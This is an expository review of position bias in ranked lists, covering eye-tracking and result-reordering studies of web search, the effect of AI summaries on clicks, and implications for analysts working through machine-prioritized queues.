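# Position bias and attention decay down ranked lists

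## What a ranked list is and four ways its order can matter

A ranked list orders items by a score, highest first. Search engines, online shops, recruitment software and fraud-detection systems all produce them. People look mostly at the top of the list, and they tend to think better of an item because it is there. Researchers use the term position bias for the effect of an item's place, apart from its content, on whether people examine and choose it. Most of the evidence comes from web search, where researchers have tracked searchers' eyes, changed the order of results without telling anyone, and analysed click records. Less of it concerns people who work through software-ranked material as part of their job, such as intelligence analysts, and it is uncertain how well the findings on searchers predict their behaviour.

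### The results page and the queue

A familiar example of a ranked list is the page of links, typically ten, that a search engine returns for a query. Each link comes with a snippet, the title and short text that represent the document. An item's rank is its position in the list, counted from 1 at the top, so a "high" rank is one near the top. Its relevance is how well it serves the reader's purpose, regardless of its rank. A search engine cannot observe relevance, so it computes a score meant to track it. *Bayesian Rational Search Engine User* (Ma, 2026) therefore treats the order of a list as a noisy proxy for relevance, which is informative even though the best item is not always first.

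To examine an item is to look at it long enough to judge it, whether or not one then chooses it. On a results page, people examine snippets and choose by clicking. The examination probability of a rank is the chance that a reader examines the item at that rank. Search engines keep a click log, which records which items appeared at which ranks and which of them people clicked, but they do not normally measure whether people examined an item.

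Many results pages now show an AI-written summary above the links. In *An Eye Tracking Study*, Allawati, McKay and colleagues (2026) recorded the gaze of 36 people on such pages. Participants looked at the summary for about 27 seconds and at all ten links together for about 15, but they still read the links in much the same pattern that earlier studies had found. Older evidence about ranked links therefore still partly applies to these pages.

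Suppose an analyst starts a shift with 400 reports waiting and time to read 60. Overnight, software has scored the reports and put the most promising at the top. This is a machine-prioritized queue, a set of separate cases, reports or leads that await human review in an order set by software. Large volumes of data create pressure to use such queues. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* that the US National Security Agency wants AI to help its analysts sift very large stores of data, and that its cybersecurity chief expects tasks that now take days or weeks to go much faster. Edmondson, a senior analyst at the US Office of Naval Intelligence, argues in *Judgment Under tempo* that analysts' professional methods must account for the selection effects built into their digital tools. The order of a queue is an obvious candidate for such an effect,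 because an analyst who works down from the top in this example will not read any report ranked 61 or below.

Each report in a queue is a separate case, so a reviewer who finds something important in one still has to review the next, whereas results on a page compete to meet a single need and a searcher can leave after finding a good one. Prevalence, the share of items that are what the reviewer is looking for, may also be very low in a queue, so that hours of work turn up nothing. Reviewers often take cases one after another, which lets earlier cases or tiredness influence their judgement of the current one. These sequential effects complicate measuring position bias, because in a queue read from the top, the fiftieth report by rank is also the fiftieth report of the day.

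Fingerprint and face examiners work from a candidate list, which holds the possible matches that a matching system returns for one search, ordered by similarity score. The items are alternatives to one another, as on a results page, but the examiner is a trained reviewer who has to make a formal decision.

### Four causes behind one log

Suppose a log of 900 searches with the same query contains 270 clicks on the result at rank 1 and 90 on the result at rank 3. This threefold difference could have four different explanations.

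The simplest explanation is that the search engine ranked the pages well. In this case, all 900 searchers examined both snippets and judged them on their merits. The page at rank 1 suited 30% of them and the page at rank 3 suited 10%. Position did not affect their choices, so the log contains no position bias despite the uneven clicks.

Or the two pages could be equally good, but fewer people examined the lower one. Suppose all 900 people examined the page at rank 1, but only 300 examined the page at rank 3 because the others skimmed past it. If 30% of the people who examined each page clicked on it, rank 1 would get 270 clicks and rank 3 would get 90. This is examination bias, the part of position bias that arises because readers examine lower items less often.

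Trust bias, the part of position bias that arises because readers judge an item they examine more favourably when it ranks high, would produce the same pattern of clicks. Suppose all 900 people read both snippets, and the pages are again equally good. Readers trust the top snippet more because the search engine put it there, and 30% of them click it. Only 10% click an equally good snippet at rank 3.

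Finally, people may read in order, judge each snippet fairly, and then stop. The rank at which a reader stops is the stopping depth. If 600 of the 900 leave before rank 3, some because they found a page they liked and others because they were discouraged, the remaining 300 click at the same 30% and the log again contains 90 clicks. Stopping is one way of not examining results, so it produces examination bias just as skimming does. It deserves separate treatment because it depends on what the reader has already found and how much time is left, and because it rules out seeing any later result. A skimmer may still notice something striking at rank 9, but a reader who quit at rank 2 can't.

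| Cause, acting alone | People who examine rank 1 | People who examine rank 3 | Share of examiners who click, rank 1 | Share of examiners who click, rank 3 | Clicks in the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 900 | 900 | 30% | 10% | 270 and 90 |
| Examination (skimming) | 900 | 300 | 30% | 30% | 270 and 90 |
| Trust | 900 | 900 | 30% | 10% | 270 and 90 |
| Stopping | 900 | 300 | 30% | 30% | 270 and 90 |

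Real logs presumably mix all four, which makes them harder to interpret. In the simplest models, the click rate is the chance that a reader examines an item multiplied by the chance of a click once the reader has examined it, and the log gives only the product. For example, 90 clicks at rank 3 could mean that 600 people examined the item and 15% of them clicked, or that 450 examined it and 20% clicked. Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis (2026), in *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model*, note that many different pairs of values can generally explain the same click data equally well. A missing click is just as hard to interpret, because it may mean that nobody looked or that people looked and were unimpressed. *Estimating Position Bias without Intrusive Interventions* (2018) starts from this difficulty.

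A bigger log does not solve this. Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025), in *Unidentified and Confounded?*, analysed a widely used family of models in which one component estimates the effect of rank and another the relevance of the document. If each document appears at only one rank, an analyst can raise the estimate for the rank, lower the estimate for the document to match, and predict exactly the same clicks. Nine million searches would make the predicted clicks more precise than 900 would, but would not help separate rank from relevance. An analyst can separate them by observing the same document at more than one rank, with enough such overlaps to link all the ranks. Failing that, closely similar documents at different ranks can serve approximately the same purpose, provided the model treats similar documents alike.

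Suppose the search engine then swaps the two results for another 900 searches. If relevance alone explained the first log, the better page still gets the 270 clicks at rank 3. Under any of the other three causes, whichever page is now at rank 1 gets them. Radlinski and Joachims, in *Minimally Invasive Randomization for Collecting Unbiased Preferences from Clickthrough Logs*, report a rough example from a search engine they built for a large archive of academic papers. Users clicked the fifth result for only about 5% of queries, but when the researchers moved the fiftieth result to first or second place, users clicked it more often than that. It is hard to believe that the fiftieth result was usually better than the fifth, so position must have mattered, even to users who were mostly academics. But we can't tell from the clicks alone whether these users had failed to look further down or had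 looked and trusted the order.

### What eye-tracking records and what it leaves out

Researchers track people's eyes to learn whether they looked at a result. The usual device lights the eyes, films the reflections and calculates where on the screen a person is looking. *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2005) describes a fixation as a spatially stable gaze of roughly 200 to 300 milliseconds, during which people take in most of what they read. Between fixations, the eyes make saccades, rapid movements of 40 to 50 milliseconds during which people probably take in very little. Researchers draw a boundary, called an "area of interest", around each result and use the fixations inside it to work out which results a person looked at, in what order, how often and for how long.

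One of these measures can change with position while another stays the same. In the study by Allawati and colleagues, participants spent about 340 seconds in total, over all their tasks, looking at the part of the page visible without scrolling, and only 82 seconds looking at the part below. Yet a single fixation lasted about 232 milliseconds on either part. The total was smaller for the lower part because participants fixated on it less often.

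For the invented log, eye-tracking could show whether 900 people looked at rank 3 or only 300, which would separate skimming and stopping from relevance and trust. The order of viewing would help distinguish skimming from stopping, since skimmers skip some results and look at later ones. But when people look at both results and click one three times as often, eye-tracking can't show whether they chose the better page or trusted the order. Participants in a study by Joachims and colleagues viewed the first two Google results almost equally often but clicked the first far more. The researchers needed separate human ratings of relevance, and reordered results, to tell whether Google had put the better page first or the participants trusted Google.

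Eye-tracking data are also a less certain record of where people looked than a map of fixations suggests. What counts as a fixation depends partly on software settings. Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski, in *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*, counted anything of 50 milliseconds or more, and a stricter threshold would have excluded some of those fixations. Hooge, Nuthmann and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamentals of eye tracking part 2*, warn that such settings, and the size of the areas of interest, can change a study's results. Eye trackers also miss some looks. When people in the 2005 Google study clicked one of the first six results, the tracker had recorded them viewing that result beforehand in between 82% and 100% of cases, depending on its rank, though they had presumably looked at it in the remaining cases too.

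Attention is measured even less directly, because researchers have to infer it from gaze. A long look can mean interest, or it can mean that the text is hard to follow. People can also look straight at something and fail to notice it. *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, a review of mistakes in reading medical scans, describes an experiment in which 24 experienced radiologists searched lung scans for nodules. The last scan contained an image of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the radiologists did not report it, although eye-tracking confirmed that 12 of them had looked directly at it. People can also take in information without fixating on it. *Visual Attention and Strategic Sophistication in the Strategic Environment Effect*, an eye-tracking study of people playing strategic games, points out that what people see in peripheral vision or work out from memory leaves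 no fixation. Fixations are decent evidence that a person had the chance to judge an item, but weaker evidence that the person did judge it. This difference matters a good deal for trained reviewers, because their employers want to know about the judging.

### When position bias is not a mistake

"Bias" here has its statistical meaning of a systematic effect, in this case the effect of position, and it often involves no error. If a ranking is any good, the next snippet down is less likely on average to be the right one, but it takes as much effort to read. A person who starts at the top and stops early therefore spends effort where it is most likely to be useful, and a perfectly rational searcher in Ma's model does the same. Trusting the ranking can also be reasonable, because a snippet gives little information about the page behind it, and the fact that a competent search engine put it first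 is further evidence.

A sensible habit usually becomes a mistake because of something outside the list. The ranking may be worse than the reader supposes. A miss may also do more harm. A searcher who overlooks the best page takes the second best, while an analyst who never reaches the report at rank 240 may have missed the only warning. Trust is a particular problem where an organisation wants the reviewer's verdict as a check on the software. If the reviewer thinks better of a report because the software ranked it high, the verdict partly repeats the software's ranking, and anyone who treats the two as independent evidence counts the ranking twice. Reports that nobody reads get no verdicts, so a ranking that places important reports too low may go uncorrected for a long time.

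These causes may not combine in a review queue as they do on a results page. An analyst who must open each report and record a decision cannot skim as a searcher can, at least while the shift lasts, and may stop for lack of time rather than because one answer was enough. Training might weaken the analyst's trust in the order, or long experience of software that is usually right might strengthen it. It is therefore an open question which of these causes affect a trained reviewer who must clear a queue.

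## Where people look on a results page

People who search the web usually look at the first two results about equally often, look less at each of the next few, and often never scroll to the rest. The classic evidence comes from an experiment at Cornell University in the early 2000s, when a Google page was mostly a list of ten links. Pages now also carry ads, local listings and AI-written summaries, so the old numbers are out of date, but the pattern has largely held for the links themselves.

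### The Cornell experiment

*Eye-Tracking Analysis of User Behavior in WWW Search* (Granka, Joachims and Gay, 2004) reported the first results. Undergraduates used Google to answer ten questions. Five asked for a particular page and five for a fact, such as the name of the researcher who discovered the first modern antibiotic. The students wrote their own queries, and nobody told them that the researchers were interested in how they read the results page. The researchers recruited 36 students and got complete eye-movement data from 26, covering 397 queries. Students took an average of 7.78 seconds to choose a result.

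Joachims and colleagues published a fuller analysis in 2005. They reported on 34 students, with usable eye data from 29, but the tasks, the eye tracker and the students' average age match the earlier paper. These are almost certainly two reports of one experiment, so they shouldn't count as independent findings. In a longer account from 2007, *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations*, Joachims, Granka and colleagues judged the students to be savvier searchers than average.

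The researchers counted a result as viewed if a student fixated at least once on the zone around it. Students viewed the first two results almost equally often and for almost the same amount of time, even though they clicked on them at very different rates. Viewing fell off quickly below rank 2.

Students generally read downwards. The researchers counted how many fixations a student made before first reaching each result. Students typically reached both of the top two results within two or three fixations, but needed many more to reach rank 3. Perhaps they compared the top two before going further.

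The researchers also worked out which results students had viewed before they clicked. Each column below covers clicks at one rank.

| Result viewed | Before clicking rank 1 | Before clicking rank 2 | Before clicking rank 3 | Before clicking rank 4 | Before clicking rank 5 | Before clicking rank 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 1 | 90.6% | 76.2% | 73.9% | 60.0% | 54.5% | 45.5% |
| Rank 2 | 56.8% | 90.5% | 82.6% | 53.3% | 63.6% | 54.5% |
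| Rank 3 | 30.2% | 47.6% | 95.7% | 80.0% | 81.8% | 45.5% |
| Rank 4 | 17.3% | 19.0% | 47.8% | 93.3% | 63.6% | 45.5% |
| Rank 5 | 8.6% | 14.3% | 21.7% | 53.3% | 100.0% | 72.7% |
| Rank 6 | 4.3% | 4.8% | 8.7% | 33.3% | 18.2% | 81.8% |

The eye tracker recorded students looking at rank 2 before 56.8% of their clicks on rank 1, and at rank 3 before 30.2%. Many students seem to have clicked the first promising result without checking the alternatives. An earlier eye-tracking study had found the same habit in most users, according to the 2007 account.

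Students viewed the top two results almost equally overall, but those figures include pages on which they clicked a lower result or nothing at all. Before clicks on ranks 2 and 3, they had viewed rank 2 more often than rank 1. Some of rank 1's lead in clicks could therefore come from students who chose it without looking at rank 2. The rest could be because the top result was better or because students trusted Google.

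The right-hand columns are less reliable. Before clicking rank 5, students had viewed rank 1 in only 54.5% of cases, which is odd if people read from the top. The tracker missed some looks, and the samples are probably tiny. Every percentage in the last two columns is a multiple of one eleventh, which suggests about 11 clicks at each of those ranks.

### The edge of the screen

Only the first five or six results fitted on the students' screens. Students looked less at results beyond that point, but gave ranks 6 to 10 roughly equal attention. Granka and colleagues found that only one student clicked rank 7, which often sat just below the edge of the screen. The table also shows the effect of the screen edge, since students had viewed rank 6 before clicking rank 5 in only 18.2% of cases, whereas for most ranks they had viewed the result immediately below the one they clicked about half the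 time.

Scrolling explains why attention drops abruptly between ranks 6 and 7, rather than declining more smoothly as we would expect if rank alone governed it. Ranks 7 to 10 start below the edge of the screen and come into view more or less together when someone scrolls. If 100 people open a page and 30 of them scroll, none of those results can have more than 30 viewers. The size of the drop therefore depends mostly on how many people are willing to scroll. Viewing is more even across ranks 7 to 10 because the people who get that far are still looking for something and can see several new results at once.

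Researchers can't apply a viewing curve from one layout to another by rank number, because rank 7 may be on the first screen of a large monitor and two screens down on a phone. The same is presumably true of any software that shows a long list one screenful at a time.

Rank and screen position changed together in the Cornell experiment, so it is hard to say how much each mattered. Experiments on phones help to separate them. *The influence of snippet length on user behavior in mobile web search* showed 31 people results with snippets of one, three or five lines. Longer snippets push lower results off the screen without changing their rank. The edge of the screen strongly influenced both scrolling and how people spread their attention over the results. *Understanding eye movements on mobile devices for better presentation of search results* compared three sizes of phone screen. Participants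 scrolled frequently on the small screen and moved their eyes less among the top links on the larger one, but they were about equally efficient at the tasks on all three.

The bottom edge of the screen still affects where people look on recent desktop results pages. In the study by Allawati and colleagues, the part visible without scrolling received most of the viewing time, although it made up only 44% of the page. The edge was not the only reason, because an AI summary occupied the top of the visible part.

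### Pages that mix links with other things

The Cornell researchers removed all ads from the pages to make them look as uniform as possible, but real pages vary more. In *A Versatile Dataset of Mouse and Eye Movements*, Latifzadeh, Gwizdka and Leiva (2025) recorded 47 people viewing saved Google results pages for shopping queries. Most of these pages carried ads. For each page, participants imagined that they wanted to buy a product and had up to a minute to click the item they would choose. The dataset covers 2,776 such searches.

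*AllSERP* (Edmonds, 2026) then labelled the other elements on these pages, including ordinary links, local business listings and the "People also ask" box of related questions. The last column below gives the number of clicks per appearance for each type of element.

| Element | Times shown | Share looked at | Clicks per 100 shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row of product ads at the top | 1,575 | 99.7% | 17.8 |
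| Local business listings | 340 | 91.5% | 7.1 |
| Ordinary link | 22,269 | 55.2% | 10.0 |
| "People also ask" box | 765 | 43.5% | 0.3 |
| Ad among the links | 9,180 | 36.4% | 1.7 |

Participants often looked at results without clicking them. They looked at nearly half of the "People also ask" boxes but clicked one only twice. They looked at local listings far more often than at ordinary links, yet clicked them less. Size and position account for some of the looking. Edmonds makes this point about the product ads, which took up a lot of space and always appeared on the first screen.

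Mixed pages also make "rank" ambiguous. When only ordinary links are counted, the first received a click 37.4% of the time. When every element in the main column is counted, the second slot received a click more often (23.3% of the time) than the first (18.5%). Within rows of four product ads, the shares of clicks from left to right were 28.9%, 22.0%, 22.0% and 27.0%. These shares come from only 159 clicks, but they don't show the steady decline found in vertical lists.

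These figures come from people who had to choose a product on pages saved in 2022 and 2023. People looking for a fact may treat the same elements quite differently.

### When an AI summary comes first

In 2024 Google began to show AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, at the top of many results pages. Participants in a study by Allawati and colleagues looked at the summary longer than at the links, even though the links contained 2.8 times as many words. They spent 170 milliseconds per word on the summary, 100 on the first link, 70 on the second, 55 on the third and 47 on the fourth. From the fifth link to the tenth, the time per word varied between 36 and 54 milliseconds without a steady decline.

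Participants' attention to the links fell steeply and then levelled off, much as in the Cornell experiment. The levelling off may be somewhat misleading, because the average for the tenth link covers only 25 of the 36 participants. The others apparently never looked at it, and counting them as zero would lower the average.

The first link received 9% of all viewing time, compared with 31% in an earlier experiment with plain pages of links. Allawati and colleagues suggest that the summary in effect moves the first link down to fourth or fifth place. But people divided their time among the links in much the same way. In both experiments, the first link received about 30% of the time people spent on links. This comparison is only rough because the two experiments had different participants and designs.

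People click less when a results page includes a summary. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* analysed the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025, including 68,879 distinct Google searches. About 18% of the searches produced a summary. People clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a link inside the summary on 1% of visits. They ended their browsing session on 26% of pages with a summary and 16% of pages without.

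These gaps don't measure the effect of the summary, because Google shows summaries more often for some kinds of search. They appeared for 60% of searches that began with a question word but only 8% of searches of one or two words. Someone who asks a simple question may need only a sentence in reply and might not have clicked even without a summary. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, found that the differences remained after they accounted for the form and length of the query and for individual habits, but they caution that their data can't establish cause. They also re-ran the searches in April instead of capturing the pages people had seen, so they may have put some visits in the wrong group.

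A randomized experiment gives better evidence of cause. For *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recruited 1,065 US desktop users to run a browser extension for two weeks. For 374 of them, chosen at random, the extension removed any AI summary and moved the results up to fill the space. Another 396 saw Google as usual, and the rest used a conversational version of it. Over 95% of each of the first two groups said afterwards that they had noticed no change or weren't sure.

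For searches that triggered a summary, people made 0.38 clicks on ordinary links per search when they saw it and 0.61 when they didn't, so the summary reduced clicks by about 38%. In a later article, Agarwal and Sen put the reduction at 39.8%. For searches that didn't trigger a summary, the two groups clicked at similar rates, as one would expect if the summaries caused the difference.

In the experiment, putting the summary at the top of the page roughly halved the clicks on each of the first three links. Clicks per search fell from 0.23 to 0.12 on the first link, from 0.09 to 0.04 on the second and from 0.05 to 0.02 on the third, and the first link still got far more clicks than the other two. The cause is unclear because removing the summary also moved every link up the screen. Some people may have found their answer in the summary, while others may not have scrolled down to the links.

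When the summary appeared lower on the page, removing it made no difference to clicks, with 0.68 per search in one group and 0.69 in the other. But Google chose where to put it, and the searches with lower summaries may have differed in other ways. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) compared summaries of publicly debated issues at the top and in the middle of a page. Those at the top shifted people's attitudes more, though not their intended behaviour or their support for policies.

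Recent evidence from phones is less direct. Goodwin, in *Most users only read a third of Google's AI Overviews*, reports a study that recorded the screens, scrolling, clicks and spoken comments of 70 US searchers, 42 of them on phones. These recordings show what was on the screen but not where people looked. Phones may also hide an AI Overview's sources until the user taps to see more, which gives people less chance to notice them.

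UCLA Anderson Review cites an estimate that as many as 68% of US Google searches in the first four months of 2026 ended without a click to a public website. A missing click was already ambiguous, and now it can also mean that the searcher got the answer from the summary. Click logs alone are therefore a poorer guide to attention than they were when students in the Cornell laboratory clicked an average of 0.9 results per query.

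## What happens when results are secretly reordered

Researchers can test how much people rely on the order of results by secretly changing it. Many people still click near the top, even though the results there are now worse, but they look further down and spend longer on the page. When the best result is at the very bottom, the share of people who click it first has ranged from about 10% to about 50%.

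### How a swap separates content from position

Most of these experiments compare two or three versions of a results page. In the normal condition, people see the search engine's own order. In the swapped condition, the first and second results trade places. In the reversed condition, all ten results appear in reverse order.

Suppose 100 people see result A above result B, another 100 see B above A, and everyone reads both snippets. In the first group, 60 click A and 20 click B. In the second, 45 click B and 35 click A. A gets more clicks than B at the same rank (60 against 45 at the top, 35 against 20 below), so content matters. Each result also gets 25 more clicks at the top than below, so position matters too. Because everyone read both snippets, those 25 clicks can't be explained by people skimming or stopping early. They come from trust bias, which later click models express as a formula.

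The argument fails if people examine the two results unequally. If 30 people in each group had read only the upper snippet, some of the 25 clicks would be due to examination bias. Researchers therefore combine the swap with eye-tracking and focus on ranks 1 and 2, which people view about equally often.

Reversing the order of results puts the weakest ones where people look first, which shows whether people notice and how much effort they will make to find something better. It is a poor way to isolate the effect of trust in the ranking, because people rarely examine ranks 1 and 10 equally.

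### The Cornell swap

Joachims and colleagues ran a second round of eye-tracking at Cornell with the same ten questions as the first. They recruited 22 students and got usable eye recordings from 16: six in the normal condition, five in the swapped and five in the reversed. Students typed their own queries into Google, and software rearranged the results before displaying them. When asked afterwards, none of the students had suspected this. Judges who had not taken part then ranked the snippets by how promising they looked.

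The table below shows what students did with the top two links. "Upper" means the link that appeared at rank 1, whether or not Google had ranked it first.

| Condition | Link the judges preferred | Pages | Clicked upper only | Clicked lower only | Clicked both | Clicked neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Upper | 36 | 19 | 1 | 1 | 15 |
| Normal | Lower | 20 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 11 |
| Normal | Neither | 29 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 19 |
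| Swapped | Upper | 28 | 15 | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| Swapped | Lower | 36 | 10 | 7 | 2 | 17 |
| Swapped | Neither | 50 | 11 | 3 | 0 | 36 |

In the normal condition, when students clicked exactly one of the two links, the better link got 19 of 20 clicks when it was on top but only 2 of 7 when it was below. If students had judged the snippets purely on content, the better link's share of clicks would have been the same in both positions.

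Google's own order could have produced part of that difference if the top link was far better whenever it was the better one, while the second link was only slightly better when it was. The swapped condition guards against this because it puts Google's first choice in the lower position. In that condition, the better link got 15 of 16 clicks when it was the upper one and 7 of 17 when it was the lower one. Joachims and colleagues (2007) calculated that a gap as large as the one in either condition would arise by chance about three times in a thousand.

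Among the pages where the judges saw no difference between the links, students clicked only the upper link on 20 and only the lower link on 4, with both conditions combined.

Students had some reason to prefer the result Google ranked first, but not a strong one. Across both conditions, the judges preferred Google's first result to its second on 72 results pages, preferred the second on 48 and had no preference on 79. Google's ranking might still have reflected information about the linked pages that was not in the snippets.

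It is less clear that trust caused the students' preference. In the first round, the eye tracker recorded a look at rank 2 before only 57% of clicks on rank 1. If the same was true in the second round, only about 11 of the 20 clicks on equally good upper links came from students who had seen both. Eleven against four still favours the upper link, but chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in eight. This calculation is rough because it applies a figure from the first round to the second. Joachims and colleagues also became more cautious. In 2005 they concluded that students had substantial trust in Google's ranking, but in 2007 they concluded only that position substantially influenced clicks, and offered trust as a conjecture.

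Another weakness is that a small group of students produced all 199 pages, so a few who habitually clicked the top link could have had a large effect on the totals. The judges also disagreed at times. When two judges each had a preference between two snippets, they chose the same one 82.5% of the time, so a student who seemed to pick the worse link may sometimes have disagreed with the judge about which was better.

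*In Google we trust* (Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues, 2007) almost certainly describes the same experiment as the 2005 paper, since the three conditions match and that paper's five authors all took part. It reported that students favoured higher links even when the snippets were less relevant. Students who received degraded results examined them more closely but still succeeded less often at the tasks.

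### A poorer list lowers the bar

Students who saw reversed pages viewed more results and clicked further down. The average rank of a click was 2.66 in the normal condition and 4.03 in the reversed one. On a ten-result page, the average would have stayed at 2.66 if students had ignored content, and increased to about 8.3 if they had clicked the same results wherever they appeared. The actual increase was about a quarter of that.

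Users also clicked on worse results when the order was reversed. Joachims and colleagues ranked the snippets by judges' opinion of their relevance, with 1 as the best. Among clicks on the first five positions, the average clicked snippet had a relevance rank of 2.67 in the normal and swapped conditions and 3.27 in the reversed condition. They called this quality bias, meaning that a click depends on the quality of the surrounding results as well as on the result itself. In the 2007 account, they compared clicks at all positions in the normal and reversed conditions, and the gap was smaller (2.10 against 2.45).

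Students may have lowered their standards because everything in view was poor, or they may have kept choosing the best of the first few results, which were now worse. Clicks per query dropped from 0.80 to 0.64, so any drop in standards was too small to keep students clicking as often as before.

Both biases make a click unreliable evidence of a page's relevance, but some patterns of clicks are still informative. Someone who skips the first two links and clicks the third has probably seen all three and chosen the third despite its lower rank. Joachims and colleagues therefore inferred that such a person preferred the clicked result to the skipped ones above it. These inferences agreed with the judges 88% of the time in the normal condition, 80% in the swapped condition and 83% in the reversed condition, and the differences could be due to chance.

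### A replication that partly disagrees

In April 2016 Schultheiß and colleagues repeated the experiment with 25 students in Germany, again using normal, swapped and reversed pages. They wrote new tasks about local topics, such as finding the homepage of a Hamburg zoo.

Reversal again made people work harder. Students spent an average of 16.5 seconds on a normal results page, 23.4 on a swapped one and 37.6 on a reversed one. Fixations rose from about 57 to 80 and then to 140.

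But these students were much better at finding the good result. Google's top result received about 80% of first clicks in its usual place, about 55% at rank 2 and about 50% at rank 10. Most of the drop therefore came from moving it down one place, and moving it down eight more lowered its share by only about 5 percentage points. The results that Google had ranked sixth to tenth got no clicks in the normal order, but each got up to 10% when the reversed order put them at the top.

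The researchers then compared the influence of position and relevance using a statistic called F, which compares the variation linked to a factor with the variation left unexplained. Position influenced where students looked more than relevance did (F = 7.5 versus 3.6), but relevance had more influence on what they clicked (F = 33.7 versus 8.3). F is only a rough guide to the size of an effect, though the gap for clicks is large.

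Position still had a clear effect on the German students' clicks, but a smaller one than Pan and colleagues found. Schultheiß and colleagues suggest several explanations for the difference. Most of their participants studied library and information science or a related subject, and may have taken courses on web searching. People might also have become better at searching in the ten years between the studies. And both samples were small enough that a few unusual people could have affected the results.

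The two teams also measured relevance differently, and each method biased the results towards the conclusion its study reached. The Cornell researchers used outside judges, whereas the German students rated the snippets themselves. Schultheiß and colleagues consider this an advantage, because what matters is how relevant a result seemed to the person choosing. But the students gave their ratings after each task, when they already knew which result had led to the answer. They probably rated that result's snippet highly, which would make clicks appear to follow relevance more closely than they did. Using outside judges has the opposite effect, because any difference of opinion between judge and student weakens the apparent link between relevance and clicks.

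Another difference probably matters as much. The German students saw fixed results pages and could not type a new query. If the top results looked poor, they could only keep reading or give up, whereas the Cornell students could try different words.

A third reversal experiment fits this explanation. Keane, O'Brien and Smyth (2008), in *Are People Biased in Their Use of Search Engines?*, asked 30 science students in Dublin to answer 16 questions about computing with a simulated Google, running as many queries as they liked. Google's first result received 70% of first clicks when it was at the top of the page and 10% when it was at the bottom. Its tenth result received 41% at the top and 2% at the bottom. A separate group of 14 students ranked sample results shown in random order, and their average rankings closely matched Google's, so people could recognise the best results fairly easily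 when they read the whole list.

The best result, when placed at the bottom of the page, got about half of first clicks from students who could not search again and about a tenth from students who could. The tasks and the students also differed, so this comparison is only suggestive.

### Seeing the best result and passing over it

Guan and Cutrell (2007) made a more controlled change than reversing all the results. In *An Eye Tracking Study of the Effect of Target Rank*, they moved only the best result for each task, placing it at rank 1, 2, 4, 5, 7 or 8, and recorded the eye movements of 18 people. As at Cornell, half the tasks asked for a particular website and half for a fact.

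The reported percentages cover each person's first visit to the results page and correspond to the following numbers of people, out of 18 in each case.

| Rank of the best result | Website tasks: looked at it | Website tasks: clicked it | Fact tasks: looked at it | Fact tasks: clicked it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 14 | 17 | 16 |
| 2 | 16 | 15 | 17 | 6 |
| 4 | 13 | 7 | 16 | 3 |
| 5 | 10 | 6 | 8 | 3 |
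| 7 | 10 | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| 8 | 10 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Fewer people looked at the best result as it moved down the list, which is examination bias. But many of those who did look at it still didn't click it. In the fact tasks, 16 of the 17 people who looked at the result at rank 1 clicked it, compared with 6 of 17 at rank 2 and 7 of 35 at the four lower ranks combined. Its snippet was the same at every rank, and the results above it were less relevant.

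This is better evidence of trust bias than the Cornell table, because it counts only people who had looked. It probably overstates the bias somewhat, because a single fixation of 100 milliseconds counted as a look, which is hardly enough time to read a snippet, and people spent less time on the best result when it was lower down.

People plausibly had less need of the ranking when looking for a website than when looking for a fact. A homepage's snippet more or less shows that it is the right homepage, but the snippet for a page that might contain a fact often doesn't show whether the fact is there. When the best result was at rank 4 or below, people clicked the first result 46% of the time across both kinds of task. They typed a new query without clicking anything 15% of the time in website tasks, but only 4% of the time in fact-finding tasks.

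Keane and colleagues doubt that trust is needed to explain people's preference for the top. People may satisfice, taking the first option that seems good enough instead of looking for the best. Someone who reads downwards and satisfices will often click the top result without comparing it with anything, whoever made the list. Keane and colleagues cite an experiment in which people preferred early items even when the results were simple text lists.

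Of the four causes, satisficing is a form of stopping. It could account for much of the Cornell and Dublin data, but it is less convincing for Guan and Cutrell's fact tasks. A satisficer who reached the best result at rank 4 would already have rejected the three above it and so should have clicked, but 13 of the 16 people who looked at it there did not. Some of them may have glanced down the list before settling on a higher result, but in that case they were choosing among results they had seen.

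Position affects people's stated preferences as well as their clicks. In *Presentation bias is significant in determining user preference for search results* (Bar-Ilan, Keenoy and colleagues, 2009), 65 people compared pairs of lists containing the same ten results, one in the search engine's order and one in an artificial order. They only slightly preferred the original order, and the difference was rarely significant. When they picked the best single result, its place on the page mattered more than the content of the snippets. Without eye-tracking, we can't tell whether this was examination bias or trust bias.

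### Lists and grids

If people rely on the order of results because a list makes it obvious, a different layout might weaken that reliance. Kammerer and Gerjets (2014), in *The Role of Search Result Position and Source Trustworthiness*, tested this with 80 university students who had no medical training. The students had to advise a hypothetical friend on two treatments for Bechterew's disease, a chronic inflammation of the spine. They had four minutes for each treatment and a page of nine results from sources that included official institutions, drug companies and forums.

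Half the students saw an ordinary list and half saw a three-by-three grid. Within each half, the most trustworthy sources came first for 20 students and last for the other 20. A separate group of students had rated how trustworthy the sources looked. The table gives averages per student.

| Measure | List, best first | List, best last | Grid, best first | Grid, best last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results viewed before the first click | 2.9 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
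| Of the three most trustworthy results, number opened | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| Of the three least trustworthy results, number opened | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Seconds spent on the most trustworthy pages | 130 | 89 | 124 | 113 |
| Arguments recalled from the most trustworthy pages | 5.9 | 4.0 | 5.6 | 5.4 |

The first and last rows cover both treatments or an average over them, and the others are per page of results.

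When results appeared in a list, their order affected which ones students opened, how long they read them and what they could say afterwards. Students who saw the reversed list opened good, middling and poor sources about equally often, which suggests that their preferences for high-ranked results and for trustworthy sources roughly cancelled out.

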